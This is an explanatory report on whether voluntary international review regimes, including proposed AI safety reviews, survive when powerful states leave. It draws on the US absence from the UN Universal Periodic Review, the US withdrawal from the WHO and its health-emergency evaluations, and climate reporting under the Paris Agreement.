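# Can voluntary international AI safety review survive the departure of its most powerful participants?

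## Voluntary review, monitoring and the ways a state can leave

In a voluntary international review, a state or a company developing a technology agrees to have its conduct assessed and can later withdraw. Governments have set up such reviews for human rights, epidemic preparedness, greenhouse gas emissions, money laundering and weapons. Since 2023 they have been building them for artificial intelligence (AI) through summits, company promises and a network of government AI institutes. The members whose conduct matters most are often the ones that can leave with the least harm to themselves, and several have left. Most of the evidence on what happens to a review afterwards comes from fields other than AI.

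### Review, monitoring and verification

In international affairs, peer review is the systematic assessment of one state's performance by other states, with the aim of helping that state improve its policies and meet agreed standards. This definition comes from *Peer Review*, Pagani's paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. The OECD's best-known peer reviews cover foreign aid. About once every five years, according to the OECD, each donor country on its Development Assistance Committee must answer to the others for its aid policies and how it carried them out. A country that ignores the recommendations faces no sanctions, as the OECD noted alongside its 2011 review of Spain.

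*Peer reviews* (Conzelmann, 2023) describes two ways such a review can still change what governments do. Officials can learn from one another, or other governments and the public can press a government that falls behind to comply. A government that stays away gives up the learning and avoids most of the pressure from its peers, though newspapers at home can still embarrass it.

Monitoring is the continuous or repeated collection of data on what participants do. A household electricity meter, for example, records consumption around the clock, but its readings include no judgment or advice. Some monitoring doesn't require consent. A satellite can photograph a building whether or not the owner agrees, so it can continue to do so after the owner's government has left.

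Verification is narrower. It means checking, by methods the other parties trust, that a participant keeps a specific rule. In sport, rivals accept a laboratory's drug test result because the athlete had no chance to tamper with the sample. Between states, the standard example is the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection of nuclear sites. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, pointed out that no earlier voluntary agreement had given an international body so much control.

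### Four ways of walking away

A state can walk away by formal withdrawal, by non-attendance, by refusing to sign, or by staying a member while no longer complying.

Formal withdrawal is the easiest way of leaving to recognise, because there is a dated document. According to Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, a government leaving an international organization usually notifies the secretariat, waits for a set period and receives an acknowledgement. The other members generally have no say.

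Non-attendance means that a state keeps its seat but stops attending. It can be hard to distinguish from withdrawal. Indonesia announced in 1965 that it was leaving the United Nations, and Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland had done the same with UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1950s. According to Helfer's *Terminating Treaties*, states that left organizations in this way soon came back, accepted that they had only paused their participation, and paid part of the dues for the time they missed.

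A state can stay outside from the start by refusing to sign. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has 95 signatories by Finke's count, and none of them has nuclear weapons.

When a state stays in an agreement but stops complying, its departure is harder to date and prove than a formal withdrawal. Russia announced that it was suspending its participation in New START, the treaty that limited Russian and American long-range nuclear weapons, and accused the United States of breaking it. Russia did not withdraw, and the treaty formally stayed in force until it expired.

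### Treaty law on leaving

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969 sets out the general rules. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must carry it out in good faith. Under Article 54, a state can leave a treaty on the terms the treaty itself lays down, or at any time if all the parties consent.

Many treaties do set terms for withdrawal. In a random sample of 142 agreements cited by Helfer, 60 per cent had an exit clause. Human rights agreements almost always had one, while more than half of the security agreements did not. The most common clause requires six or twelve months' notice but no reasons, and the withdrawal letter is seldom longer than three paragraphs. Some notice periods are much shorter or longer. Finke's survey lists three months for the Biological Weapons Convention and two years for the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The Paris Agreement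 on climate change barred withdrawal for its first three years and requires a year's notice after that.

Notice matters because, under Article 70, a departing state's duties continue until its withdrawal takes effect. Helfer argues that this discourages governments from quitting a treaty and immediately breaking its rules. Notice also gives a state time to reconsider. In 1993 North Korea called off its withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons before the notice period ended. The other members of a review can use those months to look for replacement funding and staff.

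Article 56 lets a state leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. The state must give at least twelve months' notice. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee, which oversees the covenant, concluded that no party could withdraw. The UN Secretary-General also rejected the attempt, on the ground that every other party would have to consent. North Korea submitted its overdue report to the Committee in 2000.

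That outcome makes the rule look a little stronger than it is. Helfer also lists governments that left treaties with no exit clause, and some that did not give the year's notice. Among them is the United States, which purported to quit a protocol on consular disputes with immediate effect.

A state may also argue that circumstances have changed, but Article 62 makes this difficult. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what the state still has to do. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. It must also notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months to object. Showing that a change was unforeseen would be hard in AI, where everyone expects rapid change.

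Arms control treaties often make leaving much easier by including an "extraordinary events" clause. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, allowed either side to leave if it decided that such events had "jeopardized its supreme interests". The departing side had to name the events, but it decided for itself whether they were grave enough. The United States left in 2002, and President George W. Bush cited the danger of missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. North Korea invoked a similar clause when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many parties still do not recognise that withdrawal. Finke nonetheless recommends such a clause for a future AI treaty.

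These rules apply only to treaties. The duty to give notice comes either from an exit clause or from Article 56, and neither covers a summit declaration or an informal network of agencies, such as the network of AI institutes. A government can leave such a network by not attending the next meeting. According to a 2024 report for the United Nations International Law Commission, a body of jurists that works on codifying international law, that law may still apply to non-binding agreements in some respects, and the agreements may have legal effects. The Commission is still working out what those respects and effects are. Fife (2026), who chairs its drafting committee, presented five draft conclusions in June. Informality does have one advantage for the remaining members, which is that a member that never formally left can return without a new ratification.

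Even a binding treaty has no police force to make its members comply. It lasts if each member would rather keep it than leave, given what the others would do in response. Economists call such an agreement self-enforcing. Notice periods and exit clauses discourage leaving somewhat, mostly through the harm to a state's reputation, but a powerful state can usually withstand that harm.

### Three senses of survival

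When a powerful member goes, people ask whether the arrangement "survived", and they can mean quite different things by it.

Institutional survival means that the body still exists and still meets. The law leans towards survival, but the politics are less certain. Under Article 55, a multilateral treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed to bring it into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* describes two opposing effects when a dominant regional power leaves. The organization may die sooner for lack of money, leadership and legitimacy, or the departure may work as a bargaining move, because the remaining members have a reason to change the organization to win the leaver back.

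Working survival means that reviews continue at their earlier standard. A secretariat can hold its annual meeting on schedule even if its reviewers visit half as many countries as before.

Coverage is the share of risky activity that the review still reaches. Suppose ten states accept review. One hosts 70 per cent of the risky activity, and the other nine split the remaining 30 per cent equally. Coverage is the sum of the shares of the states still under review.

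| Who leaves | Members remaining | Activity still covered |
|---|---|---|
| The large state | 9 of 10 | 30% |
| One small state | 9 of 10 | about 97% |
| All nine small states | 1 of 10 | 70% |

The membership list looks the same in the top two rows, but in one of them the review has lost most of its purpose. In the bottom row, a "collapsed" arrangement with one member covers more than twice as much as the arrangement that kept nine.

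Working survival can fail separately. Suppose the large state also paid half the budget, and the nine others are now reviewed every eight years instead of every four. The body still exists but does less, and its coverage is 30 per cent at best. Coverage may fall further if companies move their riskier work to the country that no longer takes part. Meanwhile the large state benefits from its neighbours' caution without bearing any of the burden. This free riding gives the nine a reason to question whether to continue.

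### The United States and China in frontier AI

The large states in AI are the United States and, some way behind it, China. In late 2026, companies in these two countries make nearly all frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trail proprietary models, which their makers keep on their own servers. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the day when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, which an earlier Claude had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model,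 Amazon's Ergo, trailed proprietary models by 177 days.

Other measures show a similar gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the Chinese model ranked ahead of three leading American models on a different index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5. So China is close, at least among publicly available models. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which no public index can measure.

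The difference in computing power is far larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. They bought satellite images, counted the cooling units, worked out how much heat those units could remove, and from that estimated the power available for chips. Using this and Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the site has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese site will have the capacity of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today.

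Two buildings may not be representative, but the supply of chips points the same way. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) forecasts that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia. American export controls are a large part of the reason, since they restrict China's access to advanced chips. Lower spending is another reason. Brookings, the Washington research institute, compares the roughly $53 billion that Alibaba plans to invest over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent on AI in 2025 alone.

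There is no agreed figure for each country's share of risky AI activity, and the 70 per cent in the example is invented. By computing power, though, the United States looks much like the large state in the table, and an AI review without it would miss most frontier models. If China were absent, the activity that escaped review would not stay inside China, because anyone can already download its strongest model.

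## The UN human rights review and the absence of the United States

The United States has already abandoned one large peer review by not attending. In the Universal Periodic Review, members of the United Nations take turns examining one another's human rights records. No member is exempt, and until 2025 none had permanently refused to take part. Israel missed its review in 2013 but returned within the year. The United States missed its review in November 2025 and again in November 2026.

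### How the review works

The Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states in Geneva, runs the review and takes countries in batches. It scheduled 14 for November 2025, starting with Belarus and ending with Libya (Raja, 2025, *UN: Human Rights Council regrets US no-show at its human rights review*). At three sessions a year, the Council takes about four and a half years to review all 193 UN members, and then it starts a new cycle. The first reviews took place in 2008, and the fourth cycle ends in early 2027.

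Each review is based on three documents. The state writes a national report about itself, the only one of the three that needs its cooperation. The UN's human rights office compiles the findings of UN experts, committees and agencies, and in another document summarises submissions from outsiders such as campaign groups and national human rights institutions.

The state then sends a delegation, sometimes a dozen officials or more, to a working group meeting. All Council members belong to the group, and any other UN member can take part. Some governments send questions ahead through the "troika", three states that help run the review. Ten governments did so before Eritrea's review in January 2019, according to the UN Human Rights Council's report on it. One of them was the United States, which had left the Council the year before.

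At the meeting the delegation presents its report, answers questions and hears recommendations, each from a named government. Austria, Australia and Latvia, for example, urged Eritrea to ratify the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. A state can support a recommendation or merely "note" it, and nobody can overrule its choice. Eritrea noted all three, according to a list from UPR Info (2019), a Geneva group that tracks the review.

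Some months later the full Council adopts the outcome, which consists of the working group's report, the state's response to the recommendations and any promises it has made. It adopted Eritrea's in July 2019. The Council spends an hour on each state. Magazzeni (2026), in *2026 – Human Rights Council (HRC) at 20*, called these hours "quite formalistic" because speakers mostly discuss which recommendations the state supports. Magazzeni, president of UPR Info's board, would rather they discussed what the state plans to do.

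After that, carrying out the recommendations is largely left to the state. The Czech Republic accepted 201 recommendations at its third review in 2017, including calls to eradicate discrimination against Roma and reduce the number of children in institutions. At the next review, four or five years later, other governments can ask what became of such promises. In a 2019 debate summarised by UN Geneva (2019), Tunisia said the review's effectiveness depended greatly on whether states carried out what they had accepted.

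### Why every government came

Campaigners call the review mandatory, and the Council's own rules treat cooperation as a duty, but the rules contain no penalty. They provide only that the Council will "address" persistent non-cooperation after it has tried everything else to persuade the state to cooperate. In a report on a policy dialogue, UPR Info (2026) acknowledged that the review's creators had not fully anticipated a refusal, particularly the need for tools to deal with one.

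Governments probably attended partly because the review doesn't single out any country. When the Council met on 7 November 2025, Cuba's delegate praised the review for treating countries equally whatever their size or power, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. The delegate contrasted it with the parts of the Council's agenda that target particular countries. A government that dislikes scrutiny has good reason to protect a review that also examines its critics. Attending also committed a state to little, since it could "note" a recommendation instead of accepting it. And a country's absence is conspicuous when every other country attends.

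For a while, even an American government that had little regard for the Council took part in the review for these reasons. During Donald Trump's first term, the United States left the Council but still submitted its report to the review in 2020, according to UPR Info's *The UPR: with or without USA* (2025).

### The Israeli and American absences

Israel missed its review in early 2013 in protest at what it said was bias against it. The Council responded with a decision on "non-cooperation", adopted without a vote, and set a new date. Israel took part nine months after its absence, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Skips U.N. Human Rights Review for Second Straight Year* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the American broadcaster NPR. The Council's procedure for absent states had therefore worked the only time it was needed.

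The American refusal started in a similar way. In February 2025, Trump announced that the United States was leaving the Council again, one of several withdrawals from international bodies that year. The deadline for its national report passed in early August, and on 28 August a UN official announced that the United States would not take part in the review. By then, more than 100 American civil society groups had sent in their own reports. Dawn's *US snubs UN meeting on its rights record* reported that on 7 November the Council's president, Jürg Lauber, noted that the American delegation was not in the room.

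The Council followed its 2013 precedent. It expressed regret, called on the United States to resume cooperation, asked Lauber to keep urging it to do so, and moved the review to November 2026. No state requested a vote. China joined the consensus but complained that the text was too weak because it did not explicitly urge the United States to submit a national report.

The United States was absent again on 10 November 2026. AP's *UN body agrees to postpone review of US rights record* (2026) quotes a statement in which the State Department had written, "(W)e give no credibility to the agency." CNA's *US skips UN human rights review, drawing criticism* (2026) reports that Washington also argued that taking part would imply support for the Council. The Council postponed the review again, to January 2027, and again nobody called for a vote. The European Union expressed regret, repeating a sentence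 from the year before almost exactly but adding the word "again".

The United States therefore went unreviewed in both years. The Council explained in ABC News' *The US to become first nation to fully shun* (2026) that a review requires the participation of the country concerned. In practice, this lets each state veto its own review.

Despite the federal government's absence, the UN's compilation on the United States and its summary of outside submissions remained online, and American campaigners and state and local officials travelled to Geneva in 2025. But the federal government gave no account of its human rights record and received no recommendations to support or note. Other governments had prepared questions on the death penalty and abortion restrictions for the 2026 session, but had no federal representatives to ask.

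### Whether other states followed

As of late October 2026, no other government appeared to have copied the boycott, although critics had warned that others would. In *Human Rights Council must urgently address persistent non-cooperation with the UPR* (2026), a joint statement published by the International Service for Human Rights, campaign groups named only two uncooperative states in the current cycle, the United States and Nicaragua.

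Nicaragua attended its review, presented a report and heard recommendations from every region. It then broke off cooperation and missed the adoption of the outcome, which the Council has since postponed three times. Nicaragua was probably not imitating the American boycott. Its review took place at the working group's 47th session, a year before the United States missed its own at the 50th. Nicaragua's outcome would normally have come up for adoption around March 2025, months before the United States announced that it would skip its own review. The American departure from the Council that February may have encouraged Nicaragua, but leaving the Council is different from leaving the review.

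All other governments seem to have kept attending. The working group met the following Monday to review the Marshall Islands, and it had held two more sessions by late October 2026. If those sessions were about as large as the one in November 2025, roughly 40 governments came up for review after the American boycott became public. The campaigners had strong reason to name any other absentee they knew of.

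There is reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from a single year. Most states have not yet had a review since the American boycott, so they have not had to choose whether to take part. A government that wants to stay away also has little reason to announce it years ahead.

Without the United States, the review still covers 192 of 193 states and about 96 per cent of the world's population. An AI review would lose much more if the United States left, because frontier AI developers are not spread across the world as human rights abuses are. However, the population figure leaves out what the United States does abroad, including its wars in the Middle East and its killings of suspected drug smugglers at sea, both of which the International Service for Human Rights wants scrutinised.

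### What the review changes

How much the American absence matters depends on what the review achieves when states attend. Researchers know more about how governments behave during reviews than about what they do afterwards.

Terman and Voeten (2018), in *The Relational Politics of Shaming*, studied the recommendations that governments make to one another in the review. They found that governments go easier on their strategic partners, but that a state is more likely to accept criticism from a partner. Because partners tend to ask for easier things, which states accept more readily from anyone, Terman and Voeten compared recommendations with similar content and still found that states were more likely to accept those from partners.

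*Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (Terman and Byun, 2022) found a similar pattern in the issues governments choose to raise. They raise safer issues with their friends and save those most threatening to a regime for their rivals.

These findings suggest a second loss, separate from the missing American review. The United States' many allies are the governments most likely to accept its recommendations. If it also stops questioning other countries, as it questioned Eritrea in 2019, those allies will lose a critic they might have listened to. They would be less likely to accept the same recommendation from China or Cuba.

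Carraro (2019), in *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights*, used interviews and a survey to ask officials involved in the review how well it performs, and compared it with the committees of independent experts that monitor human rights treaties. The officials thought the peer review was particularly good at putting pressure on governments. They are well placed to notice pressure, but they work inside the system, and pressure on a government in Geneva does not necessarily change what it does at home.

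There is less evidence on that last step. In *Beyond Promises* (2014), UPR Info used information from governments, campaign groups and others to report that 48 per cent of recommendations had led to some action by the midpoint between two reviews. The figure can't show how much of that action the review caused, because there is no comparison group of unreviewed states. Governments also choose which recommendations to support, and the obvious choice is something they already planned to do.

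Some recommendations require very little. In May 2019, one government recommended that another strengthen its cooperation with UN organizations and human rights mechanisms. The second government supported the recommendation, which UPR Info's database puts in its lowest category, "minimal action". Counting it as a success equal to abolishing the death penalty would make the review look far more effective than it is.

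### Universality and the price of attendance

Defenders of the review say it works because it includes everyone, and the EU told the Council in 2025 that it was "effective precisely because it is universal". They reason that no government can complain of being singled out when all of them take a turn, and that those who criticise know they will be questioned too. Once the most powerful state is exempt, others can ask why they should accept review. Eric Tistounet, the Council's first secretary, told AP that if the predominant global power doesn't show up or justify its absence, "then you are in big trouble".

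The record so far counts against the strongest version of this argument, that one state's absence will bring down the whole review. Israel's absence in 2013 did not lead other states to boycott, and the American absence has not done so yet. A slower decline is still possible. Governments might send junior officials, write thinner reports or support fewer recommendations, and attendance figures would not show any of these changes.

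The review's weakness and its full attendance probably have the same cause. Governments with poor records came because the review required almost nothing of them, and one with inspections or penalties might have lost some of them years earlier. Sceptics can reply that if the review changes little, losing one country from it changes little too. Several facts support their view that the review was weak to begin with: states can satisfy it by attending, they can note any recommendation, an hour goes to formalities, and they treat their friends gently.

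The United States left even though the review demanded little of it. Cuba's delegate said that the United States was afraid of the result, but it had taken part in earlier reviews and could have noted, rather than accepted, every recommendation it disliked. Its stated objection was to the Council itself, so a milder review would not have addressed it. Removing the penalties from a voluntary review may attract hesitant states, but it will not keep a powerful government from leaving if it rejects the body in charge.

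The Council now has to decide how long to keep postponing the American review. Rights groups wanted the Council to hold it without the Americans, using the evidence already in hand. According to NPR, UN insiders fear that this would encourage other governments to stay away, presumably because absence would become an accepted way of going through a review. Yet each postponement also shows those governments that a state can avoid questions by staying away. The American Civil Liberties Union and its allies have proposed that the UN's human rights chief instead present an update on the United States early in 2027. This would put the allegations on record without setting a precedent for reviewing absent states, but it would come from a UN official and so lack the pressure from other governments that Carraro's officials valued.

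The choice will coincide with a larger one about when to start the fifth cycle, which the Council must settle no later than its 64th session, in early 2027. The Council has appointed representatives of two or more states to consult on the process beforehand. If the United States is absent again in January, governments will be negotiating the next round of reviews without having resolved its refusal to take part in the last one.

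## Voluntary health-emergency evaluations after the United States left the WHO

The United States had a larger role in the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, than in the human rights review, where it was one critic among many. It was the WHO's largest donor and supplied many of the experts who visited other countries to judge whether they could cope with an epidemic. Since it left in January 2026, the visits have continued with other governments' money and staff, though perhaps at a slower pace.

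### How an evaluation works

The visits are part of the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment of how well a country can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks and other health emergencies. A government asks for one at least three months ahead, according to the WHO's *Joint External Evaluation*, an information note for the western Pacific. The country's own experts first score it in 19 areas, and a team from abroad then does the same, according to Prevent Epidemics' *What is the JEE?* *Second Joint External Evaluation in the Republic of Moldova* (2026) says that Moldova expected 15 visiting experts for its second evaluation in March 2026.

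Scores run from 1 to 5, and a 4 means "demonstrated capacity". The visitors and the host country agree on the scores together. In Viet Nam in July 2025, they did so after a week of discussions and site visits, and also agreed on what the country should fix first, according to the WHO's *Joint external evaluation of the International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities*. Afterwards the WHO normally publishes a report, and the government draws up a national plan that includes costs.

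Most countries do not score well in the Joint External Evaluation, even though they help to set their own scores. *Analysis of results from the Joint External Evaluation* examined 55 countries and found that the median score was below 4 on 43 of 48 indicators. The weakest indicator, on resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs, had a median of 1. One likely reason for this candour is that a low score can support a government's request for aid.

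### The American origins of a WHO review

The evaluation is voluntary, but it measures capacities that states have a legal duty to maintain. The International Health Regulations require 196 states to maintain surveillance, laboratories and other defences against disease. *The International Health Regulations and the U.S* explains that the only report these states must file is an annual self-assessment, and 195 of them filed one for 2025. A government can overstate its capacities in a self-assessment, and the external evaluation gives outsiders a chance to check.

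The method came from the Global Health Security Agenda, a US-led effort that began in 2014 with 44 countries and organizations. *Joint External Evaluations (JEE)*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes how the Agenda piloted the assessments that year in six countries, including Peru, Uganda and the United Kingdom. The WHO began its own missions in 2016, and the CDC helped write the scoring tool, training materials and guidance for evaluators. The United States also accepted evaluation itself, in May 2016 and September 2024.

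A newer WHO process, the Universal Health and Preparedness Review, is closer to the human rights review. It is aimed more at senior politicians than at technical staff and ends in a discussion among governments. The WHO's *Strengthening the global architecture for health emergency prevention, preparedness, response and resilience* (2025) reports that eleven countries had carried out voluntary assessments under it by May 2025. The Central African Republic, Portugal and Thailand took part in the first global peer review in 2024. In 2025 the process gained little more than a high-level mission to Luxembourg and a commitment from Sri Lanka. Far more states, 130, have had a Joint External Evaluation. The newer review has had less time to attract participants, but governments may also prefer getting help with planning from experts over being questioned by other governments.

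### The withdrawal and the unpaid bill

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO, which received notice two days later (Michigan Public, 2026). The order cited the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and the political influence of its member states. According to Polskie Radio, American law requires the country to give a year's notice and pay its outstanding dues before leaving. The United States gave the required notice but refused to pay the dues.

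Reports differ on how much the United States owed the WHO. Fierce Healthcare's *US to officially exit WHO despite unpaid fees totaling $260M* based its $260 million figure for 2024 and 2025 on WHO financial documents. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* put the debt at $278 million, and 1News' *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization* (2026) put it at just over $133 million. The WHO maintained that the withdrawal would not be complete until the United States paid. Lawrence Gostin, an expert on health treaties, argued in Fortune's *United States fully withdraws from WHO, United Nations health agency* (2026) that Trump also needed an act of Congress to withdraw, because Congress had approved joining. Despite these objections, the United States declared itself out on 22 January 2026. It had already stopped its funding and recalled all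 its personnel, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026).

The US withdrawal seriously reduced the WHO's funding. The United States gave $1.284 billion in 2022 and 2023 (WHO, *United States of America*, 2024), or roughly 18 per cent of the agency's budget, while China gave about $156 million. The WHO planned to cut its workforce by a quarter (domain-b, *US Formally Exits World Health Organization*) and halved its management team (Nigerian Bulletin, *United States Formally Withdraws from WHO, Triggering Budget Crisis and Global Regret*). Other governments agreed to raise their contributions to the core budget (Al Majalla, *2025 global health achievements and 2026 priorities*), but the scale of the cuts suggests that the increase replaced only part of what the United States had paid.

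Argentina's government announced in February 2025, about two weeks after Trump's order, that it would also leave. A year later, the WHO Executive Board's agenda included notices the UN Secretary-General had received about the WHO's constitution, according to the People's Health Movement (2026), a network of health activists. The agenda named no state. Argentina's dues are tiny compared with the American ones, so its exit matters less for the budget than as a sign that other governments might leave.

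The US government said it would replace its work through the WHO with direct agreements with other countries. Gostin doubted that it could reach agreements with more than a couple of dozen, and asked whether China, where many new viruses first appear, would sign one.

### Evaluations before and after

The number of evaluations fell before the United States gave notice of its withdrawal, and hardly changed in the following year. In 2023 there were 20 in Africa, according to the WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). That report includes six more countries, and the list in the WHO's *Joint External Evaluation* (2025) adds Sri Lanka, for a total of at least 27 that year. The WHO supported evaluations in 21 countries in 2024. In 2025, as the United States was withdrawing its money and staff, the WHO supported 20, according to its *Health Emergency Preparedness*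 (2026).

No annual total exists yet for 2026, but the WHO's running count allows an estimate. By that count, Bangladesh's evaluation in July 2024 was the 157th. Papua New Guinea's in August 2026 was the 196th, according to the WHO's *Many hands, one goal* (2026). Of the 39 evaluations after Bangladesh's, at least seven took place later in 2024 and 20 in 2025, which leaves at most 12 for the first eight months of 2026. At that pace, the year would end with 18 or fewer. However, at least six countries had evaluations between September and November 2024, so a busy autumn could bring the 2026 total up to 2025's.

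Papua New Guinea's evaluation is an example of a mission run without the Americans. Australia's foreign ministry supported it through a partnership with the WHO. Experts from the WHO and the UN's food agency led the team, which also included experts from Australia, New Zealand, Singapore, Tonga and the Asian Development Bank. Two years earlier, the team that visited Eswatini had included the CDC and USAID, the American aid agency, according to the WHO's *Eswatini successfully completes second Joint External Evaluation*.

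The United States' break with the WHO was probably less complete than these two teams suggest. The WHO still listed the CDC and a Pentagon agency among its preparedness partners for 2025.

The quality of the evaluations is harder to judge than their number, because nobody appears to grade the evaluators. The format has stayed the same, with 19 areas and agreed scores. Publication dates are one rough measure of whether the WHO could still finish the work on time.

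| Mission report | Visit ended | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, Tonga | May 2024 | January 2025 | almost 9 months |
| WHO, South Sudan | September 2024 | October 2025 | 12 months |
| WHO, Solomon Islands | September 2024 | December 2025 | 14 months |
| WHO, Philippines | November 2024 | December 2025 | 12 months |
| WHO, Cook Islands | May 2025 | November 2025 | 6 months |
| WHO, Vanuatu | June 2025 | March 2026 | 9 months |

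The three slowest reports were all in preparation during 2025, when the WHO was losing American money and staff. The two reports from visits in 2025 came out faster. Six reports, four of them on small Pacific states, are too few to establish that the withdrawal caused the delays, but they show no sign of lasting damage. Even when the Americans were most involved, the WHO did not publish every report. By December 2017, it had published 50 of the first 67.

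### What the scores missed in the pandemic

If the evaluations measured readiness well, countries with high scores should have done better against COVID-19. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* tested this with data from the first half of 2020. The researchers expected high-scoring countries to find their first case sooner and lose fewer people. Instead, evaluation scores had a weak positive correlation (0.37) with deaths per million, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to report slightly more deaths. The Global Health Security Index, a separate ranking by outside researchers, was also a poor predictor, with a correlation of 0.31. It had ranked the United States first in 2019, and more than a million Americans later died of COVID-19.

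These figures don't prove that the scores are worthless. Countries with better scores are often richer, have older populations and more international travel, and tend to count deaths more carefully. The date also matters, because by July 2020 COVID-19 had not yet hit many poorer countries hard. Studies of ordinary infectious diseases had found fewer deaths where scores were higher. Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, examined deaths from both COVID-19 and ordinary infectious diseases, adjusting for age, wealth and access to health care, and framed the problem as a difference between epidemics and pandemics. A working laboratory helps every year against measles or cholera, but in a pandemic much also depends on whether the government acts on the laboratory's findings and whether people believe them. *Evaluation of joint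 external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* lists mistrust of scientific evidence among the weaknesses that left countries unprepared.

The evaluators measured each country's capacity to respond, but the pandemic tested how it would act. An AI review could make the same mistake. Inspectors might confirm that a developer has a safety team, a written policy and good testing equipment without learning whether it would delay a profitable release after a bad test result.

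Yet a review of capacity has an advantage when a powerful member leaves, because the remaining members still benefit from being reviewed. In the western Pacific, such assessments helped countries, including Papua New Guinea, obtain about $68.5 million in 2025 from the Pandemic Fund, an international fund that pays for surveillance, laboratories and training. Papua New Guinea's reasons for inviting evaluators had little to do with whether the United States was still a member. A government has much less to gain from staying in a review that questions its conduct.

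### The price of replacing the United States

The WHO could replace American experts partly because it already relied on them less. CDC staff had joined more than 75 per cent of the first 67 missions. By 2024, American experts had supported nearly half of roughly 165 missions. Together these figures imply that Americans took part in no more than about a third of the missions after 2017. The WHO also had the training materials, which specialists from Singapore or Tonga could use without American help.

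Other donors can also replace the money, but they have their own priorities. Australia has an interest in the health defences of Papua New Guinea, its nearest neighbour. It is less certain that any donor has the same interest in Niger or Equatorial Guinea, both of which were awaiting evaluations in July 2025. The number of evaluations each year could hold steady while more of them go to countries with rich neighbours.

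No other country can replace the United States as a subject of review, but in health the loss is small and delayed. The last US evaluation was in September 2024, so on the usual five-year schedule its next would be due in 2029. Even then, the WHO would be missing an evaluation of only one country among almost 200. In AI, another government could pay for testers and computers, but it could not supply the American models.

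The supply of willing donors is also limited. The WHO warned in *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* (2026), issued less than two weeks after the American exit, that governments were moving money from health to defence. Those governments include the ones it would have to ask for more money if another large donor left.

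## Climate reporting and repeated US withdrawal

Papua New Guinea benefits from a health evaluation whether or not other countries have one. A country that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions, by contrast, pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other country. A powerful state's exit should therefore be most likely to discourage the others in climate agreements. This can be tested, because the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, left the Paris Agreement in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

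### How countries report under the Paris Agreement

The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target. Every five years, each country submits a pledge, formally a "nationally determined contribution", which should go further than its last one. The country must pursue policies aimed at meeting the pledge, but it has no legal duty to succeed. Pressure to keep the pledge therefore has to come from reporting and review.

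Each country files a biennial transparency report with an inventory of its emissions and an account of its progress. Some parts are required and others are only expected. PATPA, a partnership of governments that works on climate reporting, states in its *Transparency Outlook* that rich countries must report the support they have given. Developing countries "should" report the support they have received, and all countries "should" report how they are adapting to a warmer climate. The poorest countries and small island states can decide how much to file.

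A team of experts from other countries then checks the report against common rules. They look for gaps in the inventory, ask the government about its methods and recommend improvements. They are not allowed to judge whether the pledge is ambitious enough. So far most reviews have included a visit to the country. Jean (2026), in *TER implementation and outlook*, expects most reviews of the second reports to take place remotely or at a central location. The rules require a visit for a country's first report but not for every later one, so fewer visits would not in themselves be a sign of decline.

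Finally, the country answers questions from other governments, first in writing and then in person, at a session called the facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress. C2ES's *Turning Global Climate Commitments into Implementation* (2026), from an American climate policy group, describes this as a peer review that no country is exempt from and that carries no punishment. In June 2026, 37 countries presented, including China, Germany and the United Kingdom. Together they produce half of the world's emissions. Twenty-five parties asked them 148 questions, or four per country, according to UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026). (UNFCCC stands for the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parent treaty of both Kyoto and Paris, and its secretariat publishes under the same name.)

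Governments usually ask each other mild questions. C2ES found that they mostly kept to technical points, and that some countries presenting in 2025 invited difficult questions but felt they got none. Participants in the human rights review are more willing to embarrass one another.

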